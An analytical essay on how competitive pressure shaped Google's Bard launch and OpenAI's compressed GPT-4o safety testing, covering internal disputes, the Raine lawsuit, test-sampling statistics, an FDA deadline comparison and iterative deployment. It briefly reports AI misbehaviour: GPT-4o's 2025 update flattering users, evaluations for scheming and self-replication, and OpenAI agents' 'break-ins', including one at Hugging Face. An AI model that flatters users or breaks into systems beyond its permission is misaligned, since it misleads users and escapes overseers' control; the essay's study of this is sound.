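The company also changed how it reviewed products. At a meeting with the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, said that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI and told them to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group that upheld Google's AI principles, was there. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, she summed up Walker's message as "Let's get in line", but added that some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

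In the same month, Gennai told her own group that it might have to compromise, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google scored products for readiness in several categories before launch. Gennai said child safety would still need 100 per cent, but on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, a product might need only 80 or 85 per cent instead of 99. An internal presentation, described in a January 2023 New York Times report in Deccan Herald, prioritised factual accuracy and safety for a planned search chatbot. It set a lower bar for other products, where Google would try to curb problems such as toxic or dangerous content without promising to prevent them.

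Gennai gave the pace of releases as her reason for lowering the fairness threshold. In the remarks Bloomberg reported, she did not say that the company had learned anything new about the harm a biased product does. Lowering the threshold was not necessarily wrong, since 99 per cent may have been more than anyone needed. Google also kept its child-safety threshold unchanged, so competition did not override every standard.

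In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft launched its new Bing. He said Google was giving Bard to "trusted testers" first and would open it more widely in the coming weeks. He also said outside feedback and internal testing would ensure its answers met a high bar for quality, safety and accuracy. In a promotional video, Bard then got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 9 per cent, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

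Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, attributed the share price fall to investors who had hoped for more from Google while Microsoft was advancing. If that is right, investors were partly reacting to Google being behind. The fall is usually blamed on one wrong answer. Employees called the presentation "rushed" and "botched". Pichai told them that Google published the announcement when it did because news could leak once outsiders were testing Bard. In a memo, he also asked staff to spend two to four hours each testing it and said that being first does not always mean being best (CMSWire).

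### The objections and Google's replies

Some employees who tried Bard thought it was bad. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy", according to screenshots of internal discussions that Bloomberg saw. Others warned of specific dangers. One wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". The diving advice was probably the more realistic danger, because a beginner might well ask a chatbot how fast to come up, while few people will ever use one to land a plane.

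In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post. Insurance Journal reported that many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple questions, but it did not say how many.

Bloomberg based its investigation on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. People unhappy with a decision are more likely to talk to a reporter, and 18 is a small share of the roughly 80,000 employees who had access to Bard by March. Some people at the company told Bloomberg Google had done enough safety checks and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The screenshots are good evidence of what employees wrote at the time. The claims about what leaders intended, including the claim that they told safety staff not to get in the way or try to kill AI products, rest on the workers'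 accounts.

In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch because they believed Bard was not ready, even with its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputed this. She told the New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". In a statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. That group decided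 a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with continued training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In the remarks that either outlet quoted, Gennai did not deny that the recommendation was removed from the document, and she gave a reason for its removal. The accounts still differ on whether she also made the risks look smaller, which she could have done by lowering the rating of some risks while adding others to the list. Only the two versions of the document would settle that, and neither is public. If her account is right, senior leaders received a fuller list of dangers than the reviewers had written, but perhaps without the reviewers' recommendation to wait, in which case they may not have known there was one to consider.

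Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates over the risks. Its spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. Bloomberg noted that the responsible AI team had lost at least three members in January's layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes.

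### What the word "experiment" did

Google repeatedly called Bard an experiment. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post announcing Bard's public release, described it as an "early experiment" and showed a pop-up window telling users that it would not always be right. They admitted that Bard could present false information confidently, and gave the example of a houseplant whose scientific name it had got wrong. Pichai also warned employees in a launch-day memo that "things will go wrong," as quoted by Prakash (2023) in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*.

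The "experiment" label had an honest use as a warning to users. The Associated Press spent several hours using Bard and found that it readily produced warnings about its own unreliability (Fortune, 2023). Users who have read such a warning are more likely to check Bard's answers than users who treat those answers as ordinary Google results.

By Gennai's own account, calling Bard an experiment also meant that the people reviewing its risks didn't decide whether to launch it. They could list the ways it might hurt someone, but couldn't conclude that there were too many. Employees also told Bloomberg that leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. If so, the label helped protect Google's reputation, which Pichai and Dean had worried about in December, but it did less to protect a diver who followed Bard's advice.

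Executives even used the experimental label to deny that Bard had launched. At the early March staff meeting that Elias reported, an employee asked what had gone wrong at the Bard launch. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, answered that Bard "has not launched" and that Google was testing it. This was true, since only trusted testers had access, but Pichai added that the company would still call Bard experimental when it did launch.

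At the same meeting, employees asked Krawczyk why a system that was poor at facts should be used for search. He replied that Bard was a creative companion, not search, and then made a more damaging admission: "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search." Google therefore knew before it opened Bard to the public that some people would rely on it for facts.

Suppose that opening Bard to the public raised the number of users from 10,000 testers to a million people who asked the same mix of questions. Bard would then give a hundred times as many dangerous answers. To keep the expected harm the same, a warning would have to make each user a hundred times less likely to act on a dangerous answer. A pop-up is unlikely to do that, particularly since the trusted testers already knew that they were testing a product.

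An experiment ordinarily also has a result that would count as failure. Google could have said, for instance, that it would close Bard again if more than a certain share of its answers on medicine or physical safety were dangerous. Neither the launch post nor Gennai's statement included such a condition. Pichai promised in his memo that the company would "learn from it and keep iterating and improving", which committed it to continuing.

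### Whether the limits made it a staged release

Google did place real limits on access to Bard. About 80,000 employees and 10,000 trusted testers tried it before the public could, and the trusted testers had it for six weeks. The public then had to join a waiting list, which was at first open only in the United States and Britain.

| Limit at the public opening | What it reduced | What it left |
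|---|---|---|
| Waiting list in two countries | The number of users in the first days | Some people got in within hours |
| Smaller version of LaMDA | The range of tasks Bard could do well | Confident errors, including dangerous ones |
| Cap on the length of conversations | Long exchanges that wander off topic | A single harmful answer |
| Pop-up warning and disclaimers | Users' trust in the answers | No way to tell which answer was wrong |

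At least some people got off the waiting list quickly. Willison (2023) reports in *Google Bard is now live* that he got access within a few hours of signing up, as did others he had talked to, and Search Engine Roundtable described another user who had access right away. People eager enough to sign up on the first day may not be typical, and Google did not say in its launch post how many people it would admit. Search Engine Roundtable also described an early test in which Bard invented three different wrong answers about the maximum load of a washing machine. Bard gave the right answer when asked again, but a user could not have known which answer to believe without checking the manual.

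The strongest point in Google's favour is its choice of model. Pichai told Hard Fork that the company had deliberately entered a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, because it did not want to release a more capable model before it could be sure of handling it well. Releasing weaker models first makes sense if the feared harm grows with what a model can do. But staff mostly objected that Bard got things wrong, and a weaker model generally gets more things wrong. Pichai also said, ten days after Bard's release, that Google would upgrade it to more capable models very soon, perhaps by the time the interview came out.

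Google did worse at letting test results decide when to widen access. On 6 February, when the trusted testers were only starting, Pichai announced that the public would get access within weeks. Internal testing then produced the complaints, the February post and a formal evaluation that found Bard was not ready. Google still widened access roughly on the schedule it had announced. It may have had better results from the outside testers, and Gennai said that it strengthened the guardrails. But Google published no measurements from those six weeks, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bard had reached the high bar that Pichai promised.

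After the launch, Google kept a public log of changes to Bard, which it still called an experiment (Android Central's *Google Bard gets transparent with its new 'experimental updates' page*). On 10 May it moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2, according to *Google Bard*, an online timeline. That month, less than two months after the launch, Hsiao (2023) wrote about expanding Bard to more of the world and still called it an experiment. The limits Google had set on the first stage of the release were those of a gradual roll-out, in which the company widens access unless something goes badly wrong.

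### What the early launch gained and what it cost

Google could have kept Bard with its testers for another seven weeks and opened it in May, with the better PaLM 2 model, at the developer conference it had long been planning around. The competition argument therefore holds only if those seven weeks mattered.

Google released Bard almost four months after ChatGPT and six weeks after the new Bing. Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the hosts of Hard Fork, described the public's reaction as lukewarm and said that many people thought ChatGPT gave better answers. Pichai said Google learned that many users wanted help with computer code, a feature it then hurried to add. But 10,000 testers would surely have revealed such a common request. The launch may also have reassured investors and employees that Google was competing, which is a real benefit to a company that fears losing both, though hard to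 measure.

Google could also have argued that waiting would prevent little harm, because people who wanted a chatbot already had two that made mistakes. This argument has some force for ordinary factual errors. The rivals had other faults too, and Prakash recalled that one had told a reporter to leave his wife. But Google's executives had explained in December that its product was different because people trust Google's answers more and so are more likely to act on a wrong one. If that was a good reason for caution before the code red, it was still a good reason to doubt that a rival would have done the same harm.

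The harm that can be documented fell mainly on Google. The February fall in its share price had more to do with the early, careless announcement than with the March opening. The review process also suffered. Employees who worked on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had come to seem futile, and when reviewers stop objecting, a company loses information about its next product as well. Bloomberg's report, published a month after the launch, described nobody hurt by Bard's advice. This is only mild evidence that the worst warnings did not come true quickly, since a diver hurt by surfacing too fast might not tell Google or a journalist where the advice came from.

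Google made similar mistakes the following year, when its AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) argued that such stumbles by Google and Microsoft were unsurprising results of known flaws. According to Big Technology, Google moved faster in 2025 without a comparable embarrassment. Insiders gave some of the credit to Pichai, who had called one of the 2024 failures "completely unacceptable". If that is right, Google had more room to be both quick and careful in 2023 than the code red implied.

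### Was delay as dangerous as Google feared?

The fear in December 2022 was that chatbots would replace Google's search engine and take its advertising. But in the third quarter of 2025, search revenue was up 15 per cent to $56.56 billion while ChatGPT had 800 million users, Big Technology reported. Alphabet was approaching a market value of $4 trillion (Fortune, 2025). *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive used the same phrase, "code red", in a memo about competition from Google and others. By May 2026 the Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard, had 900 million regular users, according to *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

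By July 2026 Google had fallen behind again. Its most powerful forthcoming model was months late, and one employee told Axios, "We're behind" (Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*). Two of its best-known researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its free cash flow had turned negative, largely because of its spending on AI, although its cloud revenue had grown by 82 per cent. Google denied that poor morale was holding back its models. On 30 September it showed the first Gemini 4 model to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026), and in November it introduced three more (EconoTimes, *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update*, 2026).

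Google has been late at least twice, by months each time, and has remained one of the leading companies. Being late hurt it, and the 2026 episode suggests that the most harm comes from people leaving. But the lead changed hands often enough that Axios called such leads "fickle and short-lived". This is poor support for the view that a seven-week delay in the spring of 2023 would have been decisive.

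Google's success in 2025 doesn't show whether launching Bard in March was better than keeping it in testing until May, because Google did not wait and part of its later recovery may be due to the launch. Opening Bard forced the company to build a consumer chatbot, run it for the public and fix it under pressure, and Gemini grew out of that work. A start-up would have even less reason to conclude from this history that it could safely wait, since it would lack the distribution that Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) counted among Google's advantages.

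Judging the decision in hindsight is also unfair to the people who made it. In early 2023, only months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google's executives could reasonably worry about a serious threat to the search business even if it had only a modest chance of coming true. At the time, they could have compared what Google would lose by testing for a few more weeks with what the testers were reporting. They may have done so in the meeting of senior leaders that Gennai described, but no account of what was said there has come out.

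In 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, and that when ChatGPT came out Google's version "still had a lot of issues" (NDTV). The remark is ambiguous. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT, that is about when Bard appeared, and competition may have changed the date less than people assumed. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, that is roughly the delay the two reviewers had wanted.

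## OpenAI's GPT-4o: safety testing fitted to a launch date

A year after Google rushed out Bard to compete with ChatGPT, OpenAI timed its own launch around Google. It released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The staff who complained objected that they had too little time to test the model's safety. Most did not claim that it was dangerous, and many expected it to pass. Such compressed testing shortens safety evaluation to fit a launch date that has already been set.

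### One week for the catastrophic-risk tests

The Washington Post first reported in July 2024 that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The article, which the Sun Journal carried in full, cited three people familiar with the matter. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its safety framework, and testers did the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the product. One of the three sources said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process."

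The party is weak evidence, even though it is the detail people remember, because a company has to plan a party in advance and can still cancel it. The invitations do suggest that whoever planned the launch thought a bad test result unlikely, but so did many of the employees who complained. What OpenAI would have done if a test had gone badly matters more.

The company had a better answer to this than the party suggests. A representative of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, also spoke to the Post anonymously. He said he had realised time would be tight and raised it with company leaders in April, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then rehearsed the tests for a few weeks and booked human evaluators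 in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it could start testing as soon as it had the model.

The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". He said the team told itself afterwards not to do it again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

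The fallback plan was a real condition for stopping, and Google never announced one like it for Bard. It let OpenAI keep its launch date without making the test results irrelevant. But it protected users only against new faults in the final version that testers could find within the week. In the remarks the Post quoted, the representative didn't say what would have counted as alarming. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to interpret the results. A short review is adequate if every result is clearly good or bad, but much less so if one is borderline.

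GPT-4o received more safety testing than the single week that people often describe. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, reports that outside red teamers worked on successive versions from early March to late June. Ten people tested an early version, then 30 a later one, then 65. However, they concentrated on the new risks of speech, and some of their work came after the launch. Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested whether the model could act on its own, but only after the text version was public. METR found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4, and Apollo thought the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Both results were reassuring, but they came too late to affect the decision to launch.

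### Why 13 May

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI set the deadline largely because of Google. Their sources said OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features on 14 May and wanted to take attention away from them. Safety teams had nine days and worked 20 hours or more a day. (The Post's "single week" may be the same period counted differently.) The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

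OpenAI denied this account. It said only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, and that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o. Fortune's sources were anonymous, as the Post's were, because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements. The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of the same timeline in September 2024, and Fortune confirmed them with several of its own sources. That makes the account more credible, although the two outlets may have talked to some of the same employees.

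If the sources are right, OpenAI stood to lose a few days of publicity by waiting, and perhaps some standing with investors. Competition with Google explains why it held the event on 13 May, but is a much weaker reason for releasing the model that day. OpenAI could have kept most of the publicity by demonstrating the text model at the event and releasing it two weeks later. It did something similar with some of the multimedia features. Murati demonstrated spoken conversation with the model, and the company made news partly with something the public could not yet use, because it held some of those features back to continue its safety work. A model that people can try at once does attract more attention than a demonstration, and reviewers might have been more sceptical of a product they could not try.

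### The disputed persuasion result

According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI launched GPT-4o before it had finished or verified all of its safety testing, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, a risk its safety framework still covered in 2024, and told colleagues that the risk might be High. If OpenAI had correctly rated the risk High before launch, it should have delayed the release until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium.

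OpenAI replied that the model deserved its Medium rating and that the higher ratings came from a flaw in how the later tests were done. The system card gives some support for the Medium rating. For text, the company compared articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just inside Medium under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance. OpenAI rated the model's voice Low after surveying more than 3,800 people. A recording of the voice shifted opinions 78 per cent as much as a recording of a person, and a conversation with the model shifted them 65 per cent as much as a conversation with a person.

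The card's section on persuasion does not describe the later test or explain what was wrong with it. Outsiders therefore have published methods for the borderline result but not for the worse one, and cannot check whether the worse one was mistaken. OpenAI may well be right that it was, because persuasion studies are hard to do and a hurried one can easily go wrong. But if the team lacked time to verify its work, as Fortune's sources said, the reassuring results from before the launch could contain errors too.

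The company also told Fortune that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, and that this gave it confidence in its assessment. That record is decent evidence against faults that users notice and report, but much weaker evidence about persuasion, because someone who believes a chatbot's false claim has no reason to report it.

OpenAI had not promised to release the voice in May, and holding it back left time for a follow-up in the speech study. The researchers surveyed participants again a week later and found that the effect of talking to the model had almost vanished. That week alone would have used up all the time the preparedness team had for the final model.

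### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning of Google's event on the 14th. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company did a week of testing instead of months because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

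The Raines rely on press reports for their claim about the week of testing. Two of their other claims go beyond what the Post and Fortune reported. They say that OpenAI originally planned a later launch date, which neither outlet reported, and that Altman refused the extra time, though Fortune's sources named Murati. She may have been passing on his decision. Internal emails, which a lawsuit can force a company to produce, could show whether she was.

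Other parts of the complaint are weaker. The Raines cite William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. But Saunders resigned in February 2024, before the tests in question, so his evidence concerns earlier products. The Raines also say that the launch triggered the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, the next day. According to the Post, Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return as chief executive the previous November. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by another family, repeats the allegation that Altman overruled his safety team, but it quotes the same anonymous employee about the party.

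OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It argued in its court filing that he had misused ChatGPT and ignored the chatbot's suggestions to seek help (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selectively from his chats. The family's lawyer objected that the filing did not address the claim that the launch was rushed. This is an opponent's description of the filing, but OpenAI's most direct public reply about the launch date is still its denial to Fortune.

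A California court has since grouped the case with similar ones under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December 2026. The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the stricter rules of product liability do not apply. A ruling on that question would not settle why OpenAI launched GPT-4o when it did, and the allegations about Altman remain unproven.

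### How a short test misses a fault

Suppose that a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations. One trial misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, this is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| How often the fault occurs | 100 trials | 500 trials | 3,000 trials | 30,000 trials |
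|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

A team that stops after 500 trials will probably miss a one-in-1,000 fault, which will occur about a thousand times in a million conversations with the public. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 3/*p* trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault with rate *p* at least once. By the same rule, after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

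GPT-4o scored 0 per cent in 100 trials of the tasks it would need to copy itself and keep running without human help, though its true success rate could still have been up to 3 per cent. It also failed all ten trials on a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, but with so few trials its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent. OpenAI's staff also saw that in most runs the model completed some individual steps but often got stuck correcting simple mistakes, so a sudden success was less likely than the counts alone would suggest.

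The formula gives the benefit of more trials, not more time, so none of this shows that a week is too short. A computer can run 3,000 automated trials in much less than a week, and a company with a launch date can buy more computing power. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A tester may learn little more from 3,000 versions of one question than from 100, and if the fault never arises under the test conditions, *p* is zero there and no number of trials will reveal it.

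The Raines make an allegation of this sort, inferring from a safety report on a later model, GPT-5, that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. On instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent in that kind of test, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI tested it with conversations of several turns. The length of the conversations may not account for the whole gap, because the questions in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty and OpenAI may have changed the model since its release. Still, an extra month of single questions would have done little to find a weakness that appears only in long conversations, because the team would have needed to think of a different test.

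### What more time buys

More calendar time mainly lets testers think of different tests. If a fault appears under only one of 20 possible kinds of attack, and testers can devise and try two new kinds a week, they have a 10 per cent chance of having tried the right one after one week and a 50 per cent chance after five. Repeating the same attacks does not raise those chances. The Financial Times reported that testers of GPT-4, which had about six months of evaluation before its release in 2023, discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

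Staff also need time to check automated grading. In a few of GPT-4o's autonomy trials, the automatic grader recorded a success, but OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that the model had not done the task. In one case it had started the right kind of web server but skipped the requirement to run a model on it. The error made GPT-4o look more dangerous than it was. A grading error can just as easily make a model look safer than it is, and a team working 20-hour days is less likely to notice. OpenAI released GPT-4o's April 2025 update, which flattered users excessively, after automated tests that "generally looked good", as the company later wrote.

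Faults found in testing take time to repair and retest, and OpenAI had that time for the voice features it held back. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to use only a few approved voices and built a separate program that listens to the output and cuts off any other voice. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, this program caught every meaningful deviation. The company also trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices, and correct refusals rose from 83 per cent in an early version to 98 per cent in the released one. If a one-week test reveals a serious fault on the sixth day, there is no time to repair it, so the company can only fall back on an older model, delay the release, or release the model with the fault.

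Outside testers need time to get access, learn the system and set up their own tests. If the company has fixed the launch date, they may start testing only after the launch, as METR and Apollo did with GPT-4o.

There are limits to what more testing time before launch can reveal. In early tests of GPT-4o, some people said things that suggested they were forming a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote in the system card that these cases seemed harmless but that it needed to study how such effects develop over longer periods. Adam Raine used ChatGPT regularly for about seven months, and few companies would run a trial that long before a launch. Testers could simulate long conversations or pay a small group to use the model for several weeks. Either would help, but neither would show exactly how six months of nightly conversations affect a lonely teenager.

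### From months to days

OpenAI had promised more testing time after GPT-4o, but Fortune reported a similar dispute over its next major model, o1, which came out on 12 September 2024. According to Fortune's source, some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough, and Altman wanted a quick release largely to impress potential investors. The team that refines a model's helpfulness and safety normally finishes this work before a release, but it was still refining o1 weeks afterwards. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, disagreed, saying that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations".

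In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to a ZDNET article republished as Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Some had less than a week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester, who called the practice reckless (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

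OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, so it could do them faster. This is a good answer for familiar dangers, because a team that has already written its questions and pass marks can run them on a new model overnight, with enough trials to catch quite rare faults. Comparing later models with GPT-4 also sets a high standard, since nobody had tested a model of that ability before, while many later models are modest revisions of ones that testers know well. Automation helps much less with the work described above, such as inventing attacks, reading transcripts and repairing faults. OpenAI's defence would be more convincing if the company reported how many days outside testers had with each model and whether they tested the released version.

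No rule obliged the company to do so. OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), which examines the new text provision by provision, the framework lets the chief executive alone decide who carries out the evaluations, what resources they have and whether they happen at all. It asks but does not require the board's safety committee to hold the chief executive to account for skipping them. This is an interpretation of what the document permits, and OpenAI has continued to test its models. Under such rules, though, an employee who asks for another two weeks of testing depends on the chief executive's discretion.

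The next well-known dispute was over GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, shortly after Altman's "code red" memo about competition from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted to delay the model to improve it. Their concern seems to have been about quality. The report is not evidence that they thought GPT-5.2 unsafe or its safety tests too short, so accounts that treat the dispute as a repeat of GPT-4o go beyond what was reported. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped the release but was not why it came out that week, because the company had been working on the model for many months.

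Whether a complaint is about quality or safety matters for judging the executives. If they wrongly dismiss a complaint about quality, much of the harm falls on the company, because disappointed customers can go to a rival. The company may reasonably choose to release a slightly worse model now over a better one in January. More of the harm falls on other people when the complaint is about safety. The two can overlap, since a model that makes more mistakes may also give worse medical advice, but an employee who wants a delay for that reason should say so.

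### What happened to drugs approved near a deadline

AI companies have not released enough models, or enough information about them, for anyone to measure whether rushed models turn out worse. Drug approvals offer a rough comparison. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and in return aims to decide most applications within a fixed time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. It then compared how drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline fared afterwards with how drugs approved at other times did.

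The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for other drugs. If 1 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 5 per cent of these would be. The odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American label, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates are very imprecise because such events are rare, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data behind the study. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines. They also found signs in the records of the FDA's advisory committees that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group similarly had limited time to study the results for GPT-4o.

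The drugs were not assigned to their approval dates at random. Difficult applications may take longest to review and so end up close to the deadline, in which case those drugs would have had more problems however long the FDA took. OpenAI also faced a different kind of pressure. A drug reaches the FDA after years of clinical trials, and the FDA, as a regulator, can refuse it or ask for more data when the deadline arrives. OpenAI was testing its own product against a date it had chosen, after much less prior study. However, it could update GPT-4o within days, while a drug company has to recall pills from pharmacies.

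The FDA comparison gives some reason to worry about decisions made just before a deadline, but its numbers can't be applied to AI. A similar study of AI models would need data on when each company set its launch date, when testers received the final version and what went wrong after release. The public knows even the approximate length of GPT-4o's final tests only because employees talked to reporters.

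## The argument for iterative deployment, premise by premise

A chatbot can have faults that appear only after months of ordinary use, which is longer than companies test their models before a launch. The case for iterative deployment is that if a company cannot find every fault before release, it should find the rest while its models are still fairly weak. An executive who cites rivals can admit that a release is dangerous and say that waiting would be worse, whereas one who cites iterative deployment presents the release itself as a safety measure. A staff warning can then become a reason to launch, because a company has more to learn from releasing a model it understands poorly.

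### From GPT-2 to a general strategy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few paragraphs before losing coherence. It published only a smaller version because it feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, many academics thought the fear was overblown, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. It staged the release by model size rather than number of users because anyone could download the files and OpenAI could not take them back.

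Four years later, Sam Altman set out a general strategy in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that the company had to keep learning by deploying less powerful systems, to minimise situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. He argued that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He also promised that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, but he did not say what would show that it had.

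OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) tied iterative deployment to a change in how the company expected artificial general intelligence to arrive. The company had once expected a sudden leap, for which it could practise only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as it said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected a continuous series of more useful systems and thought it would learn from each how to make the next one safe, so it argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

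Altman still defended the strategy in late 2026. In an August interview, he said that OpenAI releases each generation of models to a vast number of users as soon as it can and looks for safety failures in use (虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026)). At the New York Times' DealBook summit on 18 November, he said that confronting reality was the only known way to make the technology safe (凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026)). But he had also begun to talk about slowing down. In September, he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's speed (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)). He accepted that this would have drawbacks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)).

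At DealBook, Altman described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including the one at Hugging Face, as lessons. But the Hugging Face break-in is a poor argument for releasing models, because OpenAI learned from a real accident in its own research, involving an unreleased model. Afterwards the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and it tightened security at what it called great cost.

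### What kind of harm a company can learn from

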